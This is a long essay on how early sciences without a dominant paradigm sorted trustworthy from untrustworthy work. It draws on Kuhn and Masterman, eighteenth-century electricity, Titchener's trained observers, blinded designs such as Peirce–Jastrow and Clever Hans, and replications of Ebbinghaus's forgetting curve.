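# How sciences maintained quality control before settling on a dominant paradigm

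## What does it mean for a science to have no paradigm, and what can quality control be without one?

Quality control in science is the set of practices researchers use to sort trustworthy work from untrustworthy work. In an established field, most of these practices depend on agreement. Chemists who referee a paper have similar training and instruments and agree on what a solved problem looks like, so they can usually judge a result without arguing about what chemistry is. Many fields spent their early decades without that agreement, but their members still had to decide which results to believe, whom to train and what to publish.

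The usual term for this condition, the "pre-paradigm" period, comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. Some researchers now apply the term to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The idea came to Kuhn in 1958–59, while he was working among social scientists at a research centre in California. He noticed how often they disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists seldom fought over such questions, though he doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to them.

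Kuhn traced the difference to paradigms. For him, a paradigm is an achievement that a research community accepts for a time as its model of which problems to pursue and what counts as solving them. It has to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was the paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century.

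### Rival schools, and then Franklin

Kuhn's chapter on the early stage, *The Route to Normal Science*, begins with the study of light before Newton. Several schools competed, each a group of researchers who shared teachers, methods and standards that rival groups did not accept. One school thought light was particles that bodies give off, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another included something that the eye sends out in its explanation. Each school emphasised the observations that its own theory explained best, and either made ad hoc adjustments for the rest or left them for later. Since no writer could take a common body of belief for granted, each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and chose supporting experiments fairly freely. In their books, these writers argued with other schools as much as they discussed nature. Kuhn thought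 they were scientists but that their joint output was "something less than science".

Without a paradigm, fact-gathering has little direction. No theory ranks the facts, so they all look equally relevant, and people collect whatever is easiest to find. The natural histories of the seventeenth century, which followed Francis Bacon's programme, listed the heat produced by mixing substances (a revealing fact, as it turned out) alongside the warmth of dung heaps and effects that nobody can now confirm. They also omitted important details. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce is caused by electrical repulsion, but it looked mechanical, so the compilers ignored it. Collectors who don't know which details matter have no good way to tell careful reports from careless ones.

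Kuhn's main example was electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. Some treated attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a rebound. Others considered both equally fundamental. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. This group had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion, but its theory gave several members the idea of bottling the fluid. That idea led to the Leyden jar, a glass flask of water that stores charge and can deliver a violent shock, which at least two people invented independently in the 1740s.

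Electrical theories came to be judged by whether they could explain the Leyden jar. Until 1752, according to Gauvin in *Sparks and Lightning*, the French abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet's theory had wider support than any electrical theory before it. Nollet explained attraction and repulsion by two opposing currents of fluid, but he could not account for the jar. Benjamin Franklin explained it with a theory he proposed in 1747, in which there is a single fluid that nobody can create or destroy, only move from one body to another. A body with too much fluid is positive, a body with too little is negative, and the sum stays at zero. On this theory, the inside of a charged jar has gained about as much fluid as the outside has lost.

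Franklin's theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but electricians adopted it anyway. A paradigm only has to look better than its competitors. By Kuhn's dating, electricians became able to take the foundations of their field for granted sometime between 1740 and 1780. They gradually stopped writing books for anyone interested in the subject, as Franklin had done, and began to write articles for one another. The profession ignored the holdouts. Franklin reported that one of them, Nollet, lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", except for one pupil.

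Agreement also changed what counted as a good measurement. Experimenters who used ordinary pan balances to measure electrical forces had found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin Coulomb found one in the 1780s with an apparatus that measured the force between point charges, a design he chose because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Without that belief, experimenters probably could not have known that the pan balance was the wrong tool.

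Historians have since challenged this account. Home (1967), in *Francis Hauksbee's theory of electricity*, set out to refute the assumption that electricians before Franklin worked without theory. Francis Hauksbee, an English experimenter of the early 1700s, had a theory that explained nearly all the electrical effects then known, and he used it to predict the results of new experiments. It ran into trouble only when others discovered many more effects in the 1730s. *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians still think Franklin's ideas important but now see them as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. Kuhn had allowed that such transitions were seldom as sudden as his sketch implied. If his best example is this gradual, "pre-paradigm" is better read as a matter of degree than as a strict category.

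### Schools with paradigms of their own

Home's finding fits a correction that Kuhn had begun to make before his critics asked for it. In the 1962 preface he called his before-and-after distinction "much too schematic", since something much like a paradigm guides each of the early schools. In a 1969 postscript he went further, writing that members of every scientific community, including the early schools, share a paradigm of some sort. He now held that maturity brings a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, the second edition included the postscript but left the main text essentially unaltered, so a reader who skips the postscript comes away with the view that Kuhn had given up.

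The postscript also distinguished two senses of "paradigm." Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms* describes the wide sense as a whole framework or tradition, and the narrow sense as the concrete achievement on which people build that tradition. Kuhn replaced the term in its narrow sense with "exemplar," meaning a solved problem that newcomers work through and then imitate in new cases.

Kuhn's example comes from mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, whatever the angle, and he learned to see this as like a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a real pendulum, whose weight is not concentrated at a point, by imagining it as a cluster of Galileo's point pendulums that separate in mid-swing. Their common centre of gravity would rise only as high as the place from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli treated water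 leaving a tank in the same way, particle by particle, and worked out the speed of the jet. One law, "actual descent equals potential ascent", covers all three cases, but a beginner learns almost nothing from those words alone. Beginners learn to see one situation as like another by doing the problems.

Exemplars make possible a kind of quality control that written rules cannot, because someone who has worked through them can recognise a proper solution without a checklist. But people who trained on different exemplars will recognise different solutions as proper.

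In an essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the British philosopher and linguist Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. She thought he had also run together different conditions of early fields. In what she called non-paradigm science, nobody yet has a technique that works. People gather the easy facts, interpret them speculatively and keep starting over, and the result is hard to tell from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, there are too many paradigms. Each subfield has its own technique, sometimes an advanced one, and solves real puzzles with it. But each subfield covers much less than the subject its members set out to study, and their definitions clash, so they keep arguing over fundamentals and the science makes no long-run progress.

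Masterman classed the psychological, social and information sciences of her day as multiple-paradigm sciences. *Cognitive frames in psychology* reports that psychology has no universal criteria for verifying knowledge and that each new movement habitually declares all earlier psychology a collection of misconceptions. Both symptoms match her description of such sciences well.

Under Masterman's distinction, a non-paradigm field has hardly any standards to enforce, whereas each school in a multiple-paradigm field may hold its own members to strict standards. The problem there is that a result that passes every test in one school's laboratory may be disregarded in another's. Masterman admitted that nobody using her scheme can tell at the time whether a promising technique is one more narrow line of research or the start of a unified science, because that becomes clear only after several lines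 have converged. Rapid puzzle-solving doesn't prove much either. She complained of researchers who copy one another without first examining the paradigm, and who use computers to give a false impression of scientific efficiency.

### Checks that do not need consensus

Kuhn offered no method for bringing a field to maturity. Replying to his critics in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he wrote that social scientists who hoped to improve their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals had badly misread him. A field without a paradigm has to rely on checks that work while people still disagree. There are at least six, and some apply much more widely across schools than others.

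Choosing and training people is the most local form of quality control, because a professor can pick careful students and drill them without anyone else's consent. In the Great Transition Initiative's *Democratizing Science*, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz recalls arguing in 1971 that research should be seen as craft work, in which objective knowledge depends on scientists' own commitment to quality. But training also passes on the professor's assumptions, so all the members of a school may agree only because they were taught to.

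Researchers with different theories can use the same standard instruments. Any electrician could build a Leyden jar and feel the shock, whatever his theory. But using an instrument involves assumptions too. Kuhn gave an example, which Masterman quoted in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both ran the standard test for "the goodness of air" on the gas now called oxygen. They mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and past experience led them to expect more from any other gas. Oxygen left about one volume, so both men made the same mistake and identified it as air. Only much later, and partly by accident, did Priestley try four times as much nitric oxide and find almost nothing left.

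Shared problems let schools that agree on little else compete directly, as Nollet and Franklin did over the Leyden jar. This works only while each side accepts the problem as a fair one. Electricians who thought attraction was fundamental, for example, put off discussing conduction for as long as they could.

Journals and societies can control quality by refusing work. Ravetz (2012), in *Sociology of science*, dates science's informal quality assurance (peer review, publication and replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds) to the seventeenth century, when scientific journals began. Kuhn tied specialist journals and societies to a field's first paradigm, at least from the early nineteenth century until recent times, when they acquired a prestige of their own. The two claims are compatible because Kuhn's covers only specialist journals and societies. By the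 twentieth century a young field could found a journal long before its members agreed on much, and its editors then had to choose whose standards to apply.

Open criticism requires less agreement than any of these. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to constantly criticise their theories and propose alternatives. Kuhn thought this poor advice for a mature science, but for fields without a detailed framework he called it "the very best available" strategy. His examples of these "proto-sciences" included chemistry and electricity before the middle of the eighteenth century, and many of the social sciences of his own time. He did not expect the strategy to produce steady progress, which he thought philosophy lacked despite constant criticism.

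That leaves risky predictions, which could easily turn out false. A rival who rejects a school's whole outlook can still see whether its prediction came true. Kuhn also required consistent success on some definite class of cases. Ptolemy's astronomers always predicted the positions of planets within accepted limits of error. Some of astrologers' predictions also came true, but apart from the tides and the average menstrual cycle, astrologers could not say in advance which ones would.

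To judge each of these checks, it helps to ask whether it caught errors, whether it rejected work that later proved right, and whether an outsider could verify its results. A check is not trustworthy merely because a respectable field used it.

A strict check tends to catch errors but also to reject good work that looks odd. *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science* (Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser, 2022) collects cases of both kinds. Physicists dismissed N-rays, a supposed new radiation, and cold fusion, though researchers and sponsors pursued cold fusion long afterwards. Scientists also overlooked some papers, called "sleeping beauties", on publication and came to value them years later. These seem to be rare, although a count can include only those that somebody eventually recognized.

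Fields without a shared theory have a harder time catching errors than physics does. When Joseph Weber reported gravitational waves in the 1960s and 1970s, other physicists objected that his apparatus was not sensitive enough and that his signals were far stronger than theory allowed. Critics who share no theory with the person they criticise cannot make the second objection. They depend more on verdicts that outsiders can check, because a verdict that only a school's own graduates can confirm gives its rivals no reason to change their minds.

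### Four fields, and how they were chosen

Most of the evidence comes from four histories. Experimental psychology took shape in German laboratories after Wilhelm Wundt opened one at Leipzig in 1879, and it relied heavily on practised observers' reports of their own experience. In the United States, behaviourism began to replace this approach in the 1910s, and its founders rejected such reports as evidence. Psychologists never settled on one paradigm for the whole subject.

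Plant ecologists in the early twentieth century formed regional schools that described vegetation by different methods. From the 1920s, mathematicians added theories of population growth, but ecologists had no agreed way to test them. No school fully replaced the others, and the divisions between them slowly became less important after the middle of the century as ecologists adopted common statistical methods.

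Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, brought mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and anthropologists together in the 1940s. By the 1970s it had lost most of its standing as a separate discipline in the United States, though many of its ideas remained in use in control engineering, computer science and other related fields.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists, especially in North America, rejected the idea for decades. Most earth scientists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s, so this is the only one of the four histories that ended as one would expect from Kuhn's account.

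Anyone choosing these four fields does so with hindsight. All of them left archives, textbooks and famous names, even cybernetics, which broke up. Lehmann and colleagues point out that outsiders find few traces of failed work, because failure often prevents publication and scientists tend to ignore the failures that are published. They were writing about research projects and programmes, but a whole field that failed early has probably left even fewer traces. Some of the habits that served geologists well may also have been routine in a dozen fields that failed, and historians would have no way to count those fields.

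## Whose observations did early psychologists trust?

Of the four fields, experimental psychology had the data that were hardest to check. A chemist who doubts an assistant's figure can weigh the residue again, but nobody else could observe what a participant in Wilhelm Wundt's Leipzig laboratory saw or felt. Psychologists therefore had to decide whose reports to trust, and at Leipzig they trusted people they had trained.

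### The Leipzig observer

Danziger (1990), in *Las raíces históricas del laboratorio psicológico*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from his book *Constructing the Subject*, traces the division of labour in psychological experiments to a practical need. Earlier researchers on the senses had mostly worked alone, but Wundt's students worked together in the laboratory he set up for their doctoral experiments. One person could hardly run a timing device and respond to it at the same moment, so one student handled the apparatus and another responded. The students had several names for the person who responded, including "reactor", before psychologists settled on "observer" and "subject" towards the end of the century.

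In a psychological experiment, unlike a chemical one, one person is the source of the other's data, so the result depends partly on how the two deal with each other. As a safeguard, experimenters at Leipzig did not tell the observer exactly which stimulus was coming, and they asked for an immediate response to leave no time for reflection. The observer did know what the experiment was for. Wundt thought this essential, and wrote in 1882 that experimental methods would fail in psychology wherever the participant could not be relied on to understand the psychologist's intentions.

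Early psychologists used their colleagues as observers. Professors and assistants at Leipzig, including Wundt, served as observers, and the published reports named them (Mülberger, 2022, *Early Experimental Psychology*). Psychologists of the period normally published only the reports of observers with graduate training in psychology (Schwitzgebel, 2004, *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*). Wundt reputedly refused data from anyone who had performed fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections, in which observers attended to their own experience and reported on it.

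The rule was less extreme in practice than it sounds. Most of the Leipzig data were instrument readings, such as reaction times, and simple judgements about which of two lights was brighter or which of two objects was larger. The experimenter knew the physical facts, so would soon have noticed a careless observer.

Elsewhere in *Constructing the Subject*, Danziger describes two rival arrangements. French investigators worked in a clinical style, studying individual people closely, and many of these people were patients under hypnosis. The experimenter was usually a physician, and he and the subject never swapped roles as colleagues in Leipzig did. In Britain, Francis Galton studied how people differ by measuring large numbers of them and looking for statistical patterns. Visitors to his laboratory at the London health exhibition of 1884 paid threepence each to have their eyesight, hearing,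 grip and other traits measured. They needed no skill, because Galton expected individual errors to matter little in a large enough crowd. Each arrangement suited its own questions, and a result from one was hard to use in another. Wundt, for example, could not learn how a sensation is made up from an average over thousands of strangers.

### Titchener's difference tones

The fullest account of how to train an observer comes from Edward Titchener, who studied under Wundt and then ran the laboratory at Cornell University. His *Experimental Psychology* (1901–05) is a four-volume laboratory manual of about 1,600 pages, with separate parts for students and instructors. Titchener compared the untrained observer to an untrained chemist's assistant, whom nobody would trust with more than the simplest measurements. Beginners let their attention wander, kept changing their standard of judgement, and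 didn't know what to look for in a brief experience.

One of his exercises concerns difference tones. When two notes sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a third, lower note whose frequency is the difference between theirs. The usual explanation is that the ear adds it. An ear that responded in exact proportion to the incoming sound would pass on only the two notes. If a small part of its response also depends on the square of the sound, the ear in effect multiplies the two waves together, and their product contains a wave at the difference of their frequencies.

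Titchener's students began with two whistles at about 1,584 and 1,980 hertz. Together these produce a difference tone of 396 hertz, two octaves below the lower whistle, which Titchener thought would be easy to recognise because it was deep and moderately loud. The students listened until satisfied, then moved on to whistles at 1,584 and 2,376 hertz, whose difference tone of 792 hertz is louder and one octave below the lower whistle. They then tried other intervals, quieter and shorter notes, and fainter related tones, such as the one at twice the lower frequency minus the upper (1,188 hertz for the first pair).

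The instructor could check the student's report by sounding several ordinary tones and asking which came closest to the one the student was hearing. A student who picked something far from 396 hertz was guessing or had mistaken some other sound for the tone. The check works because the instructor controls the cause, has a theory that predicts the result, and can produce a sample that others can hear to compare with the student's private experience. An outsider from a rival school could also run the check.

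Schwitzgebel points out, however, that if a trained student reports no difference tone, it is hard to tell whether the student didn't experience the tone or didn't notice it. He also doubts that the exercise always involves introspection, since listening for a difference tone feels just like listening for a faint sound in the room.

### Reports with nothing to check them against

An experimenter who asks someone to name the opposite of "hot" can tell whether the answer is right, but can't check whether a mental picture or a feeling of effort came with it. The experimenter has no theory that predicts the picture and no way of producing a sample for comparison. Titchener accepted this and made a principle of it. In *The Schema of Introspection* (Titchener, 1912), he described the "stimulus error" as the mistake of attending to the object when one should be describing the experience. Some psychologists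 had argued that introspection was unreliable because observers who saw letters for an instant reported letters that were not there. Titchener replied that such a report might be wildly wrong about the letters and still describe the observer's experience accurately.

The reply is logically sound, but if a report about letters can be wrong about the letters and still count as good, psychologists can't use the letters to identify a bad observer. Titchener wanted them to look for mistakes by every available method, but they were mostly left with comparing a report with the same person's earlier reports or with those of other trained people. He admitted that the methods of the day could not fully describe thinking, and laboratories at the time disagreed about whether thought had elements of its own.

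Wundt tried to use the pulse as an outside check on feelings. He held that a weak, quickening pulse usually went with displeasure and a strong, slowing one with pleasure. Mülberger reports that Titchener's student David Irons had argued at Cornell that bodily responses were only incidental to emotion, so researchers in Titchener's laboratory there saw no use in recording them. The two laboratories could not settle their disputes with physical measurements while they disagreed about what those measurements showed.

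Afterimages fall in between, because the experimenter controls the light but has no theory that predicts what the observer should see. In an exercise called the "flight of colours", the student sat in a dark room for five minutes, stared at a bright window for twenty seconds, then closed both eyes and described the colours that followed. Titchener wrote that beginners gave chaotic reports and that practice brought them into agreement on the sequence blue, green, yellow, red, blue, green. But he had told students to repeat the experiment until their reports were alike, which itself helped to produce the agreement.

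Other laboratories did not reliably find the same sequence. In 1913 Homuth, who required observers to practise for months, reported an image whose centre was mainly blue alternating with reddish-violet or pink, ending in brownish-yellow. William Berry reviewed the literature in 1922, found great variation and concluded that there was no consistent sequence. In 1937 Robertson and Fry objected that the earlier experimenters had worked under very different conditions, and their own experiments produced an order close to Titchener's. The disagreement may therefore have come from the lighting, or from what each laboratory taught its observers to expect. Schwitzgebel could find little later research on the question, and psychologists seem to have dropped it without settling it.

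### Should untrained people count?

The sharpest quarrel over observers concerned a much simpler experiment, in which a person presses a key on hearing a sound and a clock measures the interval. Ludwig Lange, working at Leipzig in 1886–87, found that the interval depended on where the person directed attention. In the "sensorial" reaction people concentrate on the coming sound, and in the "muscular" reaction on the movement they are about to make. Lange's three practised subjects took 123 to 137 milliseconds in the muscular form and 223 to 230 in the sensorial.

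In the journal *Mind* in 1895, Titchener reviewed ten investigations, six in Lange's favour and four more or less against. He set aside one of the four because the experimenter had told people not to adopt either extreme, and two more because the participants had no practice in the muscular form. That left James McKeen Cattell, who had mostly found no difference, and in one person had found the muscular reaction slower by 80 thousandths of a second. Titchener doubted these results for the opposite reason. He suspected that Cattell, who served as one of his own reactors, was so practised that his responses had become automatic.

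Titchener concluded that the difference was real but that not every observer could produce it, since it required a special disposition, or *Anlage*. In his own experiment with light, three people showed a difference of 82 to 97 thousandths of a second. He left out the results of seven others because they could not react consistently.

James Mark Baldwin, a psychologist at Princeton, thought the seven were the interesting ones. He had already argued, in *Types of reaction* (1895), that supposedly established distinctions were largely individual results, because the researchers had not reported what type of person was reacting. He thought a person reacts fastest with the kind of attention that habit has made easiest. One of his participants, a musician he called F, could hardly manage the muscular form, and F's two reaction times differed by 40 thousandths of a second in the opposite direction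 from Lange's.

Baldwin, in *The 'Type-Theory' of Reaction* (1896), accused the Leipzig school of begging the question. Titchener had defended the school's exclusions as covering only wholly irregular results. Baldwin answered that someone forced to attend in an unaccustomed way will react irregularly, so the irregularity may be the thing under study. A laboratory that decided in advance to discard everyone who was irregular in the muscular form might be left with a third of its participants, all supporting the reverse of Lange's law. He asked Titchener's side to publish the partial results it had thrown out, along with the reasons.

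Titchener's case was circular in a second way, though he saw this as a virtue. If people's reaction times changed when they were told to shift their attention, he took this as proof that they could control their attention and were fit for harder experiments. The difference Lange had discovered thus became an entrance test, and a laboratory that admits only people who pass it will keep confirming the discovery.

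Baldwin had the stronger logic, but his evidence was weak. He relied on a few people and decided their types mainly by questioning them, which was itself a form of introspection. He conceded that far more people on record were faster in the muscular form, though he expected the numbers to even out once laboratories tested "persons just as they come". Mülberger cites the historians Danziger and Shermer, who see the dispute as a disagreement over what counts as a valid experimental subject. If they are right, more reaction times alone could not have settled it, because the two sides disagreed about whose times to include.

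In *Reaction-Time* (1896), the Chicago psychologists Angell and Moore and an assistant followed the same people as they became practised, instead of sorting people into good and bad observers. All three served as reactors. Two were complete beginners, and the third had been out of practice for several years. They responded by hand, foot and lips to sounds and to a moving screen, and gave equal practice to the two kinds of attention.

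The three differed at first. When they responded to a sound with the hand, Angell and Jegi (the assistant) were faster if they attended to the movement, while Moore was faster if he attended to the sound. The unfamiliar kind of attention at first caused confusion and erratic times, as Baldwin would have predicted. With practice, times for both kinds of attention fell and the gap between them shrank, until in some series it was smaller than the ordinary variation in the measurements. In the longest series, both Angell and Moore ended up slightly faster when they attended to the movement.

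Angell and Moore thought each side was partly right. Habit explains why people differ when they first come into the laboratory, and the small final advantage of the muscular form agrees with Leipzig in direction, though it is well short of a tenth of a second. The experiment was limited, since Angell and Moore were two of its three reactors and began with a theory about habit. Even so, it challenged Titchener's view that training clears away noise and uncovers the true reaction. Moore's results suggest that practice altered the reaction itself. If so, a trained observer's reaction time may be valid, but only as a measurement of trained people, and it should have been reported that way.

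### Taking the trust out of the observer

Some researchers avoided the question of whom to trust. Georg Elias Müller and Friedrich Schumann, for example, separated the roles of experimenter and subject in their memory research. A decade earlier in the United States, *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow, had presented a more thorough scheme. Peirce and Jastrow wanted to test the idea, associated with the German physicist Gustav Fechner, that two sensations must differ by some minimum amount before anyone can tell them apart. Below that threshold, people should be right only half the time.

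The subject rested a finger against the end of a scale's beam, which pressed on it lightly. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then put it back, and the subject had to say which. A shuffled pack of 25 playing cards, some red and some black, decided the order, and a screen hid the operator's movements. Each time, the subject also rated his confidence from 0 to 3, with 0 meaning that it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all".

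Peirce and Jastrow both did better than chance when they believed they were guessing. Peirce gave a confidence of 0 in 706 trials and was right in 62 per cent of them. Jastrow was right in 70 per cent of his zero-confidence trials in one set of experiments and 67 per cent in another, which used smaller differences between the stimuli. As the differences shrank, both men's errors rose smoothly, with no sign of a threshold.

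The two subjects were also the authors, and both knew the hypothesis. Under the Leipzig rules, their expertise would have been the reason to trust their reports. Here the reason was the hidden cards, because wanting a threshold to exist (or not to exist) doesn't help anyone name the colour of a card they can't see. The result also counts against relying on introspection alone, since two attentive men had sensory information that they could not detect by introspection.

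The design had a flaw, reported in a footnote. Each pair of packs contained 25 red and 25 black cards, and in the later experiments the subject had unconsciously begun keeping count and answering accordingly. Towards the end of a run, he could use the count to judge which order was more likely. Tossing a coin for every trial would have prevented this.

The most famous controlled test of the period was of a horse called Clever Hans, who belonged to a Mr von Osten in Berlin and answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Many observers vouched for Hans, and von Osten seems to have been sincere. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who did not, as he describes in *Clever Hans*.

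| Test | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 right | 0 of 12 right |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

To test Hans on sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got only a few right, about as many as he would have by chance. Pfungst also found that someone who knew the answers could easily be present by mistake. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when he was supposed to have no help, but his keeper had been standing there and knew the days.

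Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. Pfungst eventually caught the signal by watching von Osten. Without meaning to, questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him.

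Von Osten had also run experiments. He believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind, so he blocked the supposed sound with ear-muffs or a placard, and the horse failed in 95 per cent of those trials. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes succeeded with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question at all. Von Osten's expectations had apparently shaped the results of his own controls. Titchener's instructors were in a similar position during the flight of colours, since their half of the manual gave the expected sequence.

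### Training as quality control

Training did make observers more consistent. Angell and Moore's reaction times became less scattered with practice, and Peirce and Jastrow attributed part of the drop in their errors to a better-trained sense of touch. Schwitzgebel credits much of what psychologists know about the structure of sensory experience to careful reports by a few trained people in this period. They mapped colour by hue, saturation and lightness, and measured the smallest differences people notice in each of the senses. These results lasted, and in most of them the experimenter controlled a physical stimulus, so others could check the reports against it.

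Titchener also had an answer to the charge that training creates bias. He thought no observer was unbiased. Untrained people, he argued, come to the laboratory with opinions about their own minds, form hypotheses after a few trials and are easily led by them, whereas a trained observer can take a suggestion "for what it's worth". This is a fair point against the idea that untrained observers are unbiased, but it doesn't show that trained observers can resist their own laboratory's suggestions, which they have heard for years and may no longer notice.

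Schwitzgebel tried one of Titchener's exercises, which uses line drawings that seem to change perspective as the eye moves across them. His reports were disorganised at first but later mostly matched the pattern Titchener described. He could not say whether he had become a better judge of his experience or whether accepting Titchener's description had changed the experience itself. An instructor who sees an observer's reports increasingly agree with the manual cannot tell which has happened either.

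In a dispute over how the strength of sensations relates to the strength of stimuli, Titchener once proposed using many observers with all degrees of training, including people prejudiced for and against the method. Schwitzgebel notes that Titchener did not generally work that way and tended to favour his own observers. Schwitzgebel proposes a narrower test, in which he would train people to report afterimages, telling them that a consistent sequence exists but not what it is. If they converged on Titchener's colours, that would be good evidence that training had sharpened their reports. If they converged only after reading the manual, the manual would be the likelier cause.

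## Could replication settle disputes in early psychology?

Another laboratory can repeat an experiment to check whether the original observers had learned to report what their instructor expected. Psychologists repeated one another's experiments from the start, although scientists began to use the word "replication" only around 1914. Results on weights and memory held up well, in one case for more than a century. Repeating experiments on feeling and thought mostly led to new disputes.

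### Weights and syllables

Gustav Fechner, the physicist whose idea of a threshold Peirce and Jastrow tested, saw repetition as a way to cancel out chance errors, such as those caused by tiredness or a lapse of attention. From 1855 he spent an hour a day experimenting on himself at home in Leipzig. In one experiment he lifted two slightly different weights, judged which was heavier and counted how often he was right. He ran 24,576 trials in 1856–57 and another 16,384 in 1858–59. According to Mülberger, he thought the second series completely confirmed the first.

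Fechner concluded that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the strength of the stimulus. He started from the physiologist Ernst Weber's finding that the smallest difference a person can notice is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 103, for example, should just be able to tell 200 from 206. Fechner counted each just noticeable difference as an equal unit of sensation. Sensation therefore rises by equal steps as the weight is multiplied by equal factors (1.03 in the example), which is a logarithmic relationship.

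More weight-lifting trials could confirm Fechner's counts but not his assumption that a sensation is a sum of units, which the philosophers Henri Bergson and Ernst Mach doubted. His second series of trials was also weaker evidence than it looked, because after two years he knew what to expect. His brother-in-law, the physiologist Alfred Volkmann, and other colleagues provided better support. They ran the experiments with light, because Fechner's eyesight was poor, and got similar results.

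In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting. He read lists of nonsense syllables aloud at 150 a minute until he could recite them without a mistake, then relearned them after an interval and calculated how much effort the earlier learning had saved. If a list takes 25 readings the first time and 20 the second, the saving is 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. Ebbinghaus forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly, saving 58.2 per cent of the original time after about 20 minutes, 33.7 per cent after a day and 21.1 per cent after 31 days.

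Ebbinghaus also noticed that repetition may not remove errors caused by an experimenter's hopes. Chance errors cancel out, but hopes may push every trial the same way. He worried about the "secret influence of theories and points of view" on his own performance, so he tried to ignore his results until the experiments were over. He hoped that his wish to know the truth would offset any wish for a particular answer. He recommended that later researchers use a subject who did not know the purpose of the study.

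Müller and Schumann partly followed this advice by separating the experimenter from the subject. Between 1888 and 1892 they ran 13 series of experiments, each lasting about 100 days, and used a rotating apparatus to show every syllable for the same length of time. They served as subjects for each other, and their only other subjects were three students.

They also tested rhythm, with the stress on the first syllable of each pair in some lists and on the second in others. The choice made little difference to the first learning, but relearning took 17 to 21 per cent longer if the subject had changed rhythm in between. Someone who repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment without controlling the rhythm might therefore find smaller savings and wrongly conclude that he had exaggerated.

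The new apparatus had the drawback of being slower than Ebbinghaus. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, point out that Müller's devices showed about one syllable a second, and that two early repetitions of the forgetting experiment allowed two seconds per syllable. Ebbinghaus had taken 0.4 seconds. With more time, people can find meanings in meaningless syllables, so the better-controlled experiments set a different task from his.

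Murre and Dros returned to Ebbinghaus's original speed. Joeri Dros, aged 22, practised on 33 lists and then spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning other lists. Murre and Dros compared his savings in relearning with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
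| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The four people forgot in much the same way, apart from Dros at 31 days. He had learned all the lists for that interval near the start, and his learning times rose by about 2.7 seconds per list for every day of the experiment. Correcting for this raises his 31-day figure to 13.7 per cent, still well below the others. Murre and Dros could not tell whether he simply forgot more than most people or whether the timetable caused the difference. They also found that Ebbinghaus's formula for the curve fitted his own data better than some of the others' data. Ebbinghaus had called the formula only a "shorthand statement" of results found once.

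Other attempts to repeat the experiment had failed. In 1971 Shebilske and Ebenholtz suggested this was because Ebbinghaus was a highly trained learner and most modern subjects were beginners. Titchener had defended his trained observers in a similar way, but this explanation is easy to check, because a beginner can practise for some weeks and anyone with a watch can then see whether the curve appears.

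Replicating Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve does not show that it holds for memory in general. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett complained in 1932 that Ebbinghaus's task had little to do with ordinary remembering, and repeating the same task can't answer that objection.

### Repetition as schooling

Many repetitions in the early laboratories were for training rather than for testing earlier findings. Students at Leipzig repeated standard experiments to learn the routine, and students at Cornell informally called their version "laboratory drill courses". These skills also marked them as members of a new profession, since traditional philosophers who discussed the mind had no training in running psychophysical experiments or analyzing the results statistically.

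Outsiders repeated experiments for their own reasons. Constantin Gutberlet, a German Catholic priest, repeated them to judge the new psychology for himself, and he argued against the materialism he found in it. In Spain, Martín Navarro Flores urged his colleagues in 1915 to repeat psychophysical experiments. He expected results different from Fechner's, which he thought would show how the Spanish mind differs from others.

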